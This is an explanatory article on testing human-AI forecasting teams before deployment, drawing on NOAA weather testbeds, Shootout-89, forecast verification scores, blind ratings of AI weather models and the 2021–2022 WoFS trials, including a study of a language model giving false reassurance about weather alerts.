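# Testing human-AI decision teams before deployment: methods from weather forecasting testbeds

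## What a weather testbed is and what it measures

A weather testbed is a standing facility and programme where the intended users of new forecasting tools, mostly working forecasters, try them under near-operational conditions before a weather service adopts them. The weather is real, either live or replayed from an archive, and the scientists who built the tool often sit in the same room. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, has thirteen testbeds and proving grounds. *The NOAA Testbeds and Proving Grounds* (Ray, Brost and colleagues, 2024) describes them as NOAA's route from research into daily operations.

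Many of the newer tools are machine-learning systems, and a forecaster who consults one becomes part of a human-AI team, meaning one or more people who see an AI system's output while making a decision. Doctors and programmers now work in such teams too. Anyone who wants to introduce such a system needs to know beforehand whether people make better decisions with it, and weather services have decades of practice at finding out. They also have an advantage over most other fields because they can check every forecast against the actual weather within hours or days.

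A model's score on past data cannot show whether the model will help forecasters. AI weather models have beaten conventional ones on standard measures of skill while using less computing time, but NOAA (2025) noted that their evaluation in operational settings had been limited. A forecaster may ignore or misread the new output, or may already have the same information on another screen. Worst, the forecaster may follow the model on the rare day when it is badly wrong.

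### A test without people

A recent test of a language model against real weather alerts shows what a model-only study can and cannot establish. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) examined Stormwise, a program that lets a voice assistant advise people on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Fadurudeen had noticed that a version without access to official alerts told the user there were no alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

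To find out how common such errors are, Fadurudeen logged alerts for four days in October 2026 and froze 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 in the United States without one, and 16 abroad. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case under five conditions, which varied its instructions and whether it received the alerts. Without the alerts, and with neutral instructions, 26 of 69 answers (38 percent) described calm conditions or no immediate threat while an alert was in force. Telling the model to admit that it could not see live alerts did not help, as 31 of 69 answers then made this error. With the alerts, no answers made it, under either neutral instructions or those that Stormwise actually uses. However, with the alerts and neutral instructions, the model made a different error in the 32 U.S. cases without an active alert, reporting some danger in 28 of them, nearly always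 at the level "minor". It reported no danger in any of these cases under the Stormwise instructions.

The design isolates causes well because it runs the same cases through the same model with the alert data or the wording changed. The measurement is weaker because Fadurudeen built the system, was the only person to label the answers, and wrote the final categories after a first pass had put the full system's rate of false reassurance at 9 percent. The logging computer was also asleep for 77 percent of the period, and the cases include almost no tornado alerts.

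Even without flaws, the study could assess only the text of the answers, because nobody used them to decide whether to take shelter. Fadurudeen makes no claim about how users would respond. A reassuring sentence may do little harm to someone whose phone has just sounded the official alarm, but a great deal to someone with no other source of information.

### Forecasters and their guidance

Severe-storm forecasting in the United States narrows in stages. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office in Norman, Oklahoma, first issues outlooks, starting days ahead. An outlook maps the probability that a hazard will occur near each point in a stated period. For tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind, "near" means within 25 miles. A watch follows when conditions favour severe storms over a region in the next several hours. Finally, a local forecast office issues a warning for a particular storm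 that is under way or about to form, and people in its path should take cover.

Before issuing any of these, a forecaster consults guidance, which means any model output or automated product. Some guidance comes from models that calculate the physics of the atmosphere, and some from machine-learning systems trained on past weather or past model runs. Some comes from ensembles, which are sets of model runs with slightly different starting conditions or settings. The spread among the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Many testbed trials include the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), an experimental ensemble of 18 rapidly updated storm forecasts for the next few hours, which covers the period between a watch and a warning. A new tool therefore adds to the many sources of guidance forecasters already have.

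### The Hazardous Weather Testbed

NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman sits between the forecasting rooms of the Storm Prediction Center and the local National Weather Service office. Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025 Program Overview and Operations Plan* that the testbed's workstations replicate those at the Storm Prediction Center. The two offices manage the testbed jointly with the National Severe Storms Laboratory, NOAA's research laboratory for severe weather.

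The work falls into two main programmes. The Experimental Forecast Program covers hazards from hours to a week ahead, over areas from several counties up to the contiguous United States. The Experimental Warning Program covers hazards from minutes to a few hours ahead, over areas as small as part of a county. Clark and colleagues count a proving ground for new satellite products as a third programme, but NOAA's page about the testbed lists only the first two.

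The forecast programme's main event is the Spring Forecasting Experiment, which has taken place every year since 2000, according to NOAA's *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*. The 2025 edition ran for five weeks, partly in Norman and partly online. On a typical day, the participating forecasters and researchers first rated the previous day's experimental forecasts against what had happened, then drew outlooks for the coming days. In the afternoon, they used WoFS to forecast storms over the next few hours.

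The warning programme imitates a local forecast office. *The Experimental Warning Program of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed* records that in its first decade the programme held 15 experiments and brought in more than 400 National Weather Service forecasters, 60 emergency managers and 30 broadcast meteorologists. Some experiments used live weather, some used archived events, and others were data-denial experiments, in which the organisers withhold a source of data to see what changes. Emergency managers have taken part since 2015 and broadcasters since 2016. NOAA's *EWP Projects* describes how their feedback shapes the way forecasters express uncertainty.

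The testbed's organisers want good tools to succeed, so they are not neutral examiners. *Research-to-Operations in the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed's Experimental Warning Program* (Smith, Andra and colleagues, 2011) quotes the testbed's charter, which gives the mission as "to accelerate the transition of promising new meteorological insights and technologies" into forecasting and warning. The tools' developers are also often present, which makes control groups and concealed labels even more important.

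The arrangement grew out of joint field projects in the 1980s. In a 1987 project, forecasters tried Doppler radar in real time, and its success helped bring about the national radar network. The Storm Prediction Center moved from Kansas City to Norman in 1997, partly because its staff wanted a larger part in research. Between 2003 and 2005, the laboratory took new radar products to local offices so forecasters could evaluate them on duty. According to NOAA's *A Timeline of HWT @ NSSL*, the forecasters often found this difficult while issuing warnings with life and property at stake. A proposal for the warning programme followed in 2005, and the present facility opened in 2006.

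That episode concerns ecological validity, which is how closely the people, tasks, tools, time pressure and stakes in a study resemble those of the real work. A local office on a tornado day has as much ecological validity as a study could need, but that realism hurt the evaluation. The testbed removes the real stakes, since nobody outside it acts on an experimental warning, but is meant to keep the other conditions realistic.

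A testbed keeps enough of forecasters' real working conditions to reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. In trials of a storm-analysis system in 2011 and 2012, forecasters found that a delay of as little as four to six minutes made the products less useful, because newer radar scans had already arrived. An evaluation on archived data would probably have missed this, since archives usually file data under the time the data describe rather than the time the data reached forecasters. Forecasters' comments on the first products from a satellite lightning sensor in 2017, together with expert evaluations, led to a complete redesign of those products before full deployment.

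NOAA tracks progress from basic research to operational use on a nine-step scale of readiness levels. Adoption can take years even after a trial. In 2019, forecasters at the testbed tried Threats-in-Motion, a form of warning that updates continuously as the storm moves. The National Weather Service plans to launch it in late 2027 (Smith, 2026, *National Weather Service plans to launch severe weather warning system late 2027*).

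### Shootout-89

As early as the summer of 1989, NOAA's Forecast Systems Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, ran Shootout-89, a comparison of six AI systems that forecast severe storms. Three were traditional expert systems, which apply rules gathered from experienced forecasters. *Shootout-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems That Forecast Severe Weather* (Lampru, Bullas and colleagues, 1991) describes the other three as a linear formula with a small expert system attached, a program that looked for similar days in the past, and a model built from research on how experts weigh evidence.

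Moninger, Flueck and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *SHOOTOUT-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems that Forecast Severe Weather*, which was written while the experiment was running and put online much later. Each weekday from mid-May to mid-August, most of the systems gave probabilities of nonsignificant, significant and severe weather for that afternoon and evening in each of four zones. "Severe" meant hail at least three quarters of an inch across, wind of at least 50 knots, or a tornado. A full-time coordinator collected the outcomes, partly by telephoning observers in places where radar suggested a storm.

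After 32 days, two of the systems were up to 36 percent better than a forecast that repeated the usual summer frequency of the weather being predicted, and the worst system was 50 percent worse. Moninger (1989), in *Shootout-89*, reported that by the end the systems were generally about as skilful as the trivial methods of repeating the historical frequency and assuming that the present weather will persist.

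Two expert systems were best at telling significant weather from nonsignificant, and both required sophisticated meteorological judgements from the person running them. One of the systems in the experiment, WILLARD, required the meteorologist to answer as many as 40 questions before it produced a forecast. Another, KASSPr, required the meteorologist to draw the expected positions of fronts and troughs on the screen. With only one summer's data, Moninger could not tell how much of the advantage came from the rules in the software and how much from the operator.

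The organisers had foreseen part of this and planned to check whether different operators would get different forecasts from the same data. But they decided not to compare the systems' forecasts with those of working forecasters, because the verification data were unreliable and the study was exploratory. Shootout-89 therefore scored several human-AI teams under the names of their software, and did not compare them with a meteorologist working without it.

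### What to compare with what

A trial needs an estimand, the exact quantity its comparison is meant to estimate. A trial of a new forecasting tool has four conditions to choose from. In an example with invented numbers, each condition is tested on the same 40 tornadoes and produces the same number of false alarms.

| Condition | Tornadoes forecast, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Forecaster alone, with observations only | 18 |
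| AI alone | 31 |
| Forecaster with the old tools | 26 |
| Forecaster with the old tools plus the new AI | 29 |

Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the absence of an AI system as the baseline. In weather forecasting, that baseline could be a forecaster working from observations only or one who also has the old tools. The gain from the full set of tools is eleven tornadoes over the first baseline, while the gain from the new AI is three over the second. A weather service deciding whether to install the new AI needs the smaller number, because no forecaster will go back to working from observations only.

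The table also shows that the new tool helps the forecaster, but the team still falls two short of the AI alone. The team therefore does not achieve complementarity, which means doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. A trial with only the last two conditions would measure the uplift correctly but would not show that the forecaster makes the tool's forecasts worse.

In practice, it is hard to change only one condition at a time. In the 2025 Spring Forecasting Experiment, one planned evaluation compared morning outlooks with afternoon updates made with WoFS. By the afternoon, participants also had newer observations, the forecast period was three hours shorter, and individuals rather than a group drew the maps. The comparison is a fair test of whether an update is worth issuing, but it cannot isolate the effect of WoFS because any improvement reflects all of these changes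 together.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that control participants with ordinary internet access may also be exposed to AI, either in a search engine or by using a commercial chatbot after hours. This is less of a problem for a testbed as long as the product being tested is unreleased.

Small samples are a problem in both fields, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends rich description of how people work with the system over formal hypothesis tests, arguing that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such studies. That reasoning does not apply to a weather service, which must eventually decide whether to install the tool. For that decision, it needs both a description that can explain why the tool helped and an estimate,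 with its uncertainty, of how much it helped.

A trial should also record reliance, the degree to which a person's decision follows the system's output, because performance alone does not show how the team reached its result. Reliance is judged from behaviour rather than stated trust. A forecaster who drafts a 10 percent chance of hail, sees 40 percent from the AI and issues 35 has relied on it heavily, even if they later report little trust in it. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. To tell them apart, a trial has to record what the person saw and decided, and preferably also what they would have decided before seeing the system's output.

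### Scoring the forecasts

Meteorologists score yes-or-no forecasts by counting four outcomes. For example, on 1,000 occasions when a tornado was possible, 40 tornadoes might occur. A forecaster might correctly predict 30 of them, miss 10, issue 20 false alarms, and correctly forecast no tornado on the other 940 occasions.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 30 hits | 20 false alarms | 50 |
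| Forecast "no" | 10 misses | 940 correct negatives | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The probability of detection is the share of events that the forecaster correctly forecast, 30/40 = 0.75. The false alarm ratio is the share of "yes" forecasts that were not followed by an event, 20/50 = 0.40. Some studies give its complement, the success ratio, here 0.60. A forecaster can raise the probability of detection to 1 by saying "yes" every time, but the false alarm ratio would then be very high, so the two scores should be read together. The critical success index combines them by dividing the hits by all cases in which an event was forecast, observed or both, 30/(30 + 10 + 20) = 0.50.

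The index deliberately leaves out the 940 correct negatives. Counting them would make this forecaster right 97 percent of the time, barely better than the 96 percent anyone could get by saying "no" on all 1,000 occasions.

These scores are still the field's standard measures. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, used them to compare StormScope, an AI model trained on satellite, radar and lightning data, with WoFS. For moderate to heavy rain half an hour ahead, StormScope detected 75 percent of the radar echoes against 47 percent for WoFS, with a success ratio of 75 percent against 55. Its critical success index was 76 percent higher. Forecasters at the 2026 Spring Forecasting Experiment also gave its forecasts a median rating of 8 out of 10 in 111 evaluations. These are strong results for the AI alone, but neither the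 scores nor the ratings measure the warnings a forecaster would issue when using StormScope.

Outlooks give probabilities, so they need other scores. Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster who says "30 percent" on 200 occasions sees about 60 events. One who sees only 40 has been overstating the risk. Pathak and colleagues found that both StormScope and WoFS overstated the risk, StormScope less so. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who repeats the long-term frequency every day will be well calibrated without distinguishing one day from another.

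The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect. Consider five days:

| Day | Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
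| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.79, so the Brier score is 0.158. The number means little without a reference, because rare events give low scores to almost any cautious forecast. The Brier skill score supplies one:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the reference)

Events occurred on two of the five days, and a reference forecast of 0.4 every day would have scored 0.24. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.158/0.24, or about 0.34. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. In the interim results of Shootout-89, skill ranged from −0.50 for the worst system to 0.36 for the best.

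The last common score, the area under the ROC curve, measures only ranking. A forecaster who gives probabilities can turn them into "yes" or "no" at any threshold, and each threshold has its own probability of detection and false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions without an event, which is 20/960, or about 0.02, in the tornado table. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio. Plotting the probability of detection against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering). The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen day with an event had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen day without one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The five days form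 six such pairs, and the forecast ranks all of them correctly except day 2 against day 3, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Halving all five probabilities doesn't change their order, so the area stays at 0.83, but the Brier skill score falls from 0.34 to almost exactly zero. Halving also changes decisions. An emergency manager who acts whenever the chance reaches 30 percent would have acted on three of the days with the original forecasts, catching both events with one false alarm. With the halved forecasts, the manager would have acted only once and missed one of the events.

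## Blind ratings of AI weather models in the Spring Forecasting Experiment

Participants in the Spring Forecasting Experiment have rated AI models of the global atmosphere since 2024, alongside the conventional models that weather services already use. In 2025 the organisers hid the models' names so that reputation could not affect the ratings. The ratings measure how forecasters and researchers judge a model's output once they know what the weather did, not whether they would have forecast better with that output.

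### A day in the 2025 experiment

Under the operations plan by Clark and colleagues, each day from Tuesday to Thursday began at 8:30 with a half-hour review of the previous day's severe weather. At 9:00 the participants split into three groups, each with some people in Norman and some online, and each group rated a different set of models and outlooks. After a short tutorial, participants filled in their ratings on their own before the discussion, which kept a confident colleague from swaying the scores.

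Forecasting began with a weather briefing at 11:00. Three teams then drew outlooks collectively until 12:30, one for the same day, one for the next day, and one for days three and four. After lunch and a second briefing, participants worked individually. Those in Norman spent an hour writing a mesoscale discussion, a short forecast of how storms will develop over a limited area in the next few hours. They then updated the day's outlook using WoFS and other guidance. Online participants wrote similar discussions while trying out a new display for WoFS. On Mondays, introductions replaced the ratings, and Fridays ended at noon after a wrap-up that included objective scores.

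### The shared ensemble

Many of the conventional models in the experiment belong to the Community Leveraged Unified Ensemble (CLUE), a pool of storm-scale forecasts from several agencies. The organisers ask contributors to use common settings wherever possible, because otherwise a difference in quality could come from the grid, the starting conditions, the treatment of rain and ice, or the way each laboratory turned its output into maps. In 2025 CLUE had 23 members from NOAA, NASA and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Most had a grid spacing of 3 km, and every group supplied at least 49 standard fields hourly on the same grid.

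With so much held constant, a laboratory can change one setting and see its effect. One NOAA laboratory ran the same model with grid spacings of 3 km and 3.5 km to see whether forecasters would notice the difference. The coarser grid needs about a quarter fewer columns of calculation, so it would save computing time every day if it proved good enough. Another laboratory ran two versions of a model that differed only in how they represent the formation of rain, hail and snow. If the forecasts in such a pair differ by more than chance would explain, the changed setting is the cause.

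CLUE also supports less controlled comparisons, including one in which participants rated the main models of several NOAA laboratories and NASA against the model that forecasters currently use. Those models differ in many ways, so the ratings can help a weather service choose among them, but developers cannot use them to identify which component to fix.

### AI global models seven days ahead

The AI global models were not part of CLUE, but the organisers applied some of the same logic to them. These models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of decades of past weather on a regular grid. To make a forecast, they also need a description of the current atmosphere, usually from a conventional forecasting centre. A bad forecast can therefore come from the AI model or from its starting conditions.

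*Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, by Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, reports how participants rated five AI models in 2025 without being shown the models' names. The models were Google's GraphCast, a version of GraphCast that NOAA had tuned on its own data, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Some runs used starting data from NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, and others used ECMWF's. The blind comparison also included the conventional GFS and ECMWF models.

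Participants compared forecasts for the seventh day with the analysis, a centre's best estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere. They concentrated on the wind and pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground. This pattern shows whether conditions will favour severe storms over a region, although no model can place an individual thunderstorm a week ahead.

| | US starting conditions | European starting conditions |
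|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, GraphCast tuned by NOAA, Pangu-Weather, Aurora | GraphCast, AIFS, Pangu-Weather, Aurora |
| Conventional model | GFS | ECMWF |
| Highest-rated AI model | Pangu-Weather | AIFS |
| AI models against the conventional one | All except Aurora rated higher | Most rated very similarly |

The AI models were rated higher than the US model and about the same as the European one, which Clark and colleagues call the most skilful conventional global system in the world.

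Participants also directly compared two runs of GraphCast with different starting conditions. They found that the run with European starting conditions better captured the position and strength of weather systems. The run with US starting conditions tended to make the jet streams too weak. However, the organisers judged each run against the analysis from its own centre, so the two runs were not judged against the same reference. This difference probably had little effect on the comparison, because two centres' analyses usually differ by far less than the error in a seven-day forecast.

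### Why Aurora's smooth maps scored poorly

Participants rated Aurora poorly with both sets of initial conditions. They found its maps much smoother than those of the other models, often with very weak winds. Yet in its developers' objective tests, Aurora had outperformed ECMWF's high-resolution model at all lead times up to ten days.

A model can receive both verdicts because of how developers train it. Training adjusts the model to reduce an average error, often the squared difference between forecast and outcome at each point on the map. According to an abstract in NOAA's *Participant Welcome Packet* (2026) for a modelling workshop, squared error penalises a misplaced feature twice, once where the feature should have been and again where the model put it.

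Suppose a jet stream with winds of 50 metres per second is equally likely to pass over point A or point B, and the other point will have winds of 20 metres per second. The table gives the total squared error of two possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Error if the jet is at A | Error if the jet is at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at A, 20 at B | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 35 at both | 450 | 450 | 450 |

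The blurred forecast has half the average error, although winds of 35 at both points will never occur. The position of most jets is uncertain a week ahead, so training of this kind favours blurred maps. Training on absolute errors can have a similar effect, because when a jet has three or more equally likely positions, a map with no jet has the lowest average absolute error.

Severe-storm forecasters have good reason to dislike such a map. Strong winds aloft help thunderstorms organise and persist, so a forecast of 35 metres per second understates the danger wherever the jet ends up. Someone who only needs the smallest average wind error might still prefer Aurora.

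Training is a likely cause of Aurora's smoothness but cannot be the full explanation, since GraphCast was also trained to minimize squared error and participants rated it above the GFS. Developers can reduce the smoothness by training with a different score. NOAA scientists retrained the agency's AI ensemble with one that rewards both accuracy and a realistic spread among the forecasts. The new version was much less blurred and about as accurate on most variables.

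Ratings and scores can also diverge when the maps are sharp. Pathak and colleagues compared their StormScope model with NowcastNet, another AI model that forecasts the next few hours. NowcastNet had a slightly higher critical success index for moderate and heavy rain. But in case studies of severe storms, it broke the rain into fragments that did not resemble the observed storms, while StormScope reproduced the storms' organisation better. The index counted whether strong radar echoes occurred within areas 33 km across, so it measured little of a storm's shape, which forecasters use to judge what the storm may do next.

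### The 2026 ratings

The 2026 experiment ran from 27 April to 29 May and covered about ten AI models and ensembles, including most of the previous year's entries, NOAA's AI versions of its global models, and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Participants again compared runs with US and European starting conditions. NOAA's workshop abstracts describe this design but give no rankings, and the agency scheduled a talk on the AI results for a separate workshop in August (NOAA, 2026). Two developers have meanwhile published ratings of their own models.

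NVIDIA researchers built StormScope with scientists from the National Severe Storms Laboratory. Adam Clark, a lead organiser of the experiment, co-wrote the StormScope paper. Forecasters clearly preferred StormScope to WoFSCast, an AI imitation of WoFS. They did not compare it directly with WoFS, so Pathak and colleagues rely on WoFSCast's similarity to WoFS for that comparison. In 2025, participants rated WoFSCast nearly as highly as WoFS for the first three hours, but between three and six hours its maps often became too smooth and showed false features in the corners.

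The other developer, the weather company OpenSnow, reports that its StormNet model came first among forecasts of severe storms three to seven days ahead. It says StormNet beat entries from NCAR, the University of Oklahoma, Storm Prediction Center meteorologists and Google DeepMind in every week of the experiment and at every lead time. Participants saw each unnamed forecast beside the storm reports and rated its usefulness from 1 to 10.

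OpenSnow has a stake in the result, and NOAA's abstracts neither confirm nor contradict it. Other sources support parts of the account. Before the ratings were complete, Snider (2026) wrote in *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* that NCAR's system would take part. Snider also explains that the entries needed adjusting because NCAR's system gives only a single probability for any severe hazard, whereas StormNet gives separate probabilities for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. OpenSnow therefore merged StormNet's forecasts into one for severe weather of any kind.

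The merging was necessary, but it affects how to interpret the first-place result. Suppose the chances at one location are 5 percent for a tornado, 15 percent for hail and 15 percent for damaging wind. If the hazards occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 31 percent. If they overlap as much as those numbers allow, the chance is only 15 percent. So participants rated StormNet together with a rule for combining its outputs. They did not rate its ability to tell a tornado threat from a hail threat a week ahead, which OpenSnow presents as its distinguishing feature.

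The Google entry was also a composite, because WeatherNext 2 forecasts general weather and its output has to be converted into probabilities of severe storms. NSF NCAR's *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts* describes how NCAR did this in 2026 with a second AI model, which it trained on three years of WeatherNext 2 forecasts. NCAR averaged the ensemble's 64 forecasts, which smooths out detail. The testbed probably used this product. If so, StormNet beat one way of using Google's model, and a better conversion might have changed the ranking.

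### What hiding the names can and cannot do

Hiding the models' names stops participants from rating them by reputation. Otherwise, a forecaster who has trusted the ECMWF model for years might rate a poor map from it too generously, and one who distrusts AI might look harder for mistakes in GraphCast. Developers who take part might also favour their own models.

But participants can sometimes recognise a model from how its forecasts look. Anyone who had noticed Aurora's smoothness in the first week could probably recognise it in the second, and false features in the corners would identify WoFSCast. Participants could also learn what the models' forecasts look like outside the experiment. Radford (2025) describes a public website that shows AI forecasts, labelled with the models' names, next to conventional ones to familiarise users with their characteristics. The site showed most of the AI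 models in the 2025 experiment in real time, so a participant could have looked up the forecast being rated.

The organisers cannot remove these clues without removing some of the qualities they want people to judge, but they could ask participants to guess each model's name after rating it. With five unnamed models, random guesses would be right about one time in five, and a much higher rate would show that the blinding had failed.

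The ratings also cover few weather situations, a problem that hiding the models' names does not solve. Ratings on four mornings a week for five weeks cover at most 20 days. OpenSnow says hundreds of forecasters produced its score, but people who rate the same map on the same morning are judging the same weather. A few weeks of an unusual pattern could favour one model however many people rate it. If the 2026 participants split into three groups, as in 2025, only some of them would have rated StormNet.

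### From a good rating to a better forecast

A highly rated model may add little to what forecasters already have. Suppose the existing guidance is right on seven days out of ten. Model A is right on those seven days and one more. Model B is right on only six days, but they include all three on which the existing guidance is wrong. Participants would rate A above B, but a forecaster who always knew which source to trust would be right on eight days with A added and on all ten with B added.

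Real forecasters do not always know which guidance to trust, and B could mislead them on the four days when it is wrong and the old guidance is right. A model's value therefore depends on whether people can recognise in advance when it will be wrong. Ratings cannot measure this, because participants in the morning session have already seen the outcome when they rate the forecasts.

The rest of the 2025 experiment also could not show whether the AI models improved human forecasts. Participants rated the AI global models' forecasts for seven days ahead but drew their own outlooks for no more than four days ahead, so there was no seven-day human forecast for the models to improve. Clark and colleagues gave every team access to all the available guidance for drawing the outlooks, so a good outlook could not be credited to any one model.

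The plan for 2026 came closer to testing how people use the systems. Participants were to write mesoscale discussions from live forecasts by WoFS, WoFSCast or a new version of WoFS, and then rate all three systems the next day. If the organisers assigned the systems at random and scored the discussions without knowing which system each writer had used, they could compare those scores with the participants' ratings. In 2021 and 2022, the testbed had already compared outlooks by forecasters with and without access to WoFS.

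## Storm forecasts made with and without new guidance, 2021 and 2022

The Hazardous Weather Testbed ran controlled trials of new guidance in the springs of 2021 and 2022, entirely online because of the pandemic. Each afternoon, two groups of participants drew outlooks for the same storms, and only one group had the new tool. Gallo, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *WoFS and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS). Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, gave WoFS to both groups and a machine-learning product to only one. In both trials, National Weather Service forecasters generally drew better outlooks with the new tool. The evidence is stronger for hail and wind than for tornadoes, and the published significance tests overstate its strength.

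The organisers had already tried WoFS in 2019, when two National Weather Service forecasters used it to draw outlooks in 13 cases. The outlooks were skilful, and *Exploring the Watch-to-Warning Space* (2022) describes cases where the forecasters corrected errors in the guidance. But nobody drew outlooks for the same storms without WoFS, so the organisers could not tell how much of the skill came from WoFS.

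### WoFS and its machine-learning product

WoFS covers a square 900 km on each side, which its operators move each day to where they expect severe storms. The system keeps 36 slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. Every 15 minutes it compares them with new radar and satellite observations and corrects them, making larger corrections where the estimates disagree more. To produce a forecast, it runs 18 of them forward on a 3 km grid. According to *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2022 Program Overview and Operations Plan* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2022), new forecasts start every half hour and extend three or six hours ahead. The first maps appear about 25 minutes after a run starts.

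A 3 km grid is too coarse to represent a tornado, so forecasters look for indirect signs, such as a rotating updraft, and judge what it means when, say, 7 of the 18 forecasts show one.

The machine-learning product, WoFS-ML-Severe, does part of this interpretation. It first combines a storm's positions over half an hour in the 18 forecasts into one patch on the map, called a storm track. It then calculates numbers that summarise the storm's strength inside the track, the state of the surrounding atmosphere, the disagreement among the forecasts, and the track's size and shape. A statistical model converts these numbers into the probability that the storm will produce a tornado, large hail or damaging wind. The developers trained the model on past WoFS forecasts, counting a track as a hit if it contained a report of the hazard.

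These probabilities are for individual storms, whereas an outlook gives the probability of a hazard near each point, so participants had to convert one into the other. If a storm has a 40 percent chance of producing hail somewhere along its track, the chance of hail in a town at one end of the track is lower. But a town close to two such tracks may face a higher chance than it would from either storm alone.

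The 2022 version also had explanation graphics. Participants could click on a storm track to see a chart of five influential inputs and where the storm's values fell among those of past storms that had produced reports.

### Two control groups

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Existing models, radar and other observations | WoFS, plus any other online weather data |
| Group with the new tool | The same, plus WoFS | The same, plus the machine-learning product and its explanation graphics |
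| Hours forecast (US Central time) | 5–6, 6–7 and 7–8 pm | 4–5 and 5–6 pm |
| Estimand | Gain from adding WoFS to existing guidance | Gain from adding the machine-learning product to WoFS |

The 2022 control group made the test harder. In 2021 the new tool, WoFS, gave forecasters new information about the day's weather because it takes in radar data far more often than most models do. The machine-learning product tested in 2022 gave them almost none, because it calculates its probabilities from WoFS forecasts that the control group could also open. It could add only what its developers had extracted from past storms, in a form that was quicker to read. A skilled forecaster with enough time might have reached the same conclusions from the WoFS maps alone.

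The timing also helped the 2022 control group. In 2021 the organisers left an hour between the last outlooks and the first forecast hour, so that participants could not wait and project the storms forward from radar. In 2022 participants finished at about 3:45 pm and the first forecast hour began at 4:00 (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2022, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2022 Preliminary Findings and Results*). Projecting radar echoes forward works well over such short periods, so the product could help less.

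Both comparisons changed more than the guidance. In 2021 the WoFS group drew its outlooks directly over WoFS maps, while the control group used a different viewer, so part of the difference between the groups could come from the software (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2021, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2021 Preliminary Findings and Results*). In 2022 the group with the product also received the explanation graphics and a daily introduction to the tools, so the trial estimates the combined effect of all three.

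### Results of the 2021 trial

The 2021 trial covered 23 days. Each group included two National Weather Service forecasters, whom Gallo and colleagues call experts. The organisers kept the experts' outlooks separate and averaged those of the other participants, who included researchers, model developers and some other forecasters, into one consensus outlook per group. "Expert" here means an operational forecaster, since many of the other participants also knew a great deal about severe storms.

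Participants first drew outlooks for two of the three hours, then updated these later in the afternoon and added the third hour. The next day, participants sorted the outlooks into five categories from "poor" to "excellent", and the organisers converted the categories into ratings from 1 to 5. These ratings covered 18 of the 23 days.

Raters gave the experts' final outlooks higher average ratings when the experts had WoFS. The differences were statistically significant for all three hazards and largest for wind. For the initial outlooks, the tornado difference was not significant. The consensus outlooks received similar ratings with and without WoFS.

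Scores against storm reports were more mixed. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.7 for every group, hazard and hour. Experts with WoFS had the highest area for tornadoes in all three hours, but for hail and wind only in the first hour. Gallo and colleagues also used the fractions skill score, which compares the forecast and observed coverage of a hazard within a neighbourhood and so gives some credit for a near miss. On this score, experts did better with WoFS for every hazard and hour except tornadoes and hail in the first hour and wind in the last. The consensus outlooks for tornadoes and wind scored worse with WoFS than without it.

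On their maps, experts with WoFS drew more contours on average than the control group, often because they marked several separate areas of danger. On 3 May they marked a northern group of storms that the control group missed, and the local office issued warnings for those storms. On 27 May one expert with WoFS drew a broad area of high hail probabilities and the other drew several areas, but neither outlook was clearly better than the control group's single, compact areas.

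Experts in both groups gave hail and wind probabilities well above the observed frequencies. This bias was about equally large in both groups, so WoFS neither caused nor corrected it. Forecasters may overforecast because they regard a missed storm as much worse than a false alarm.

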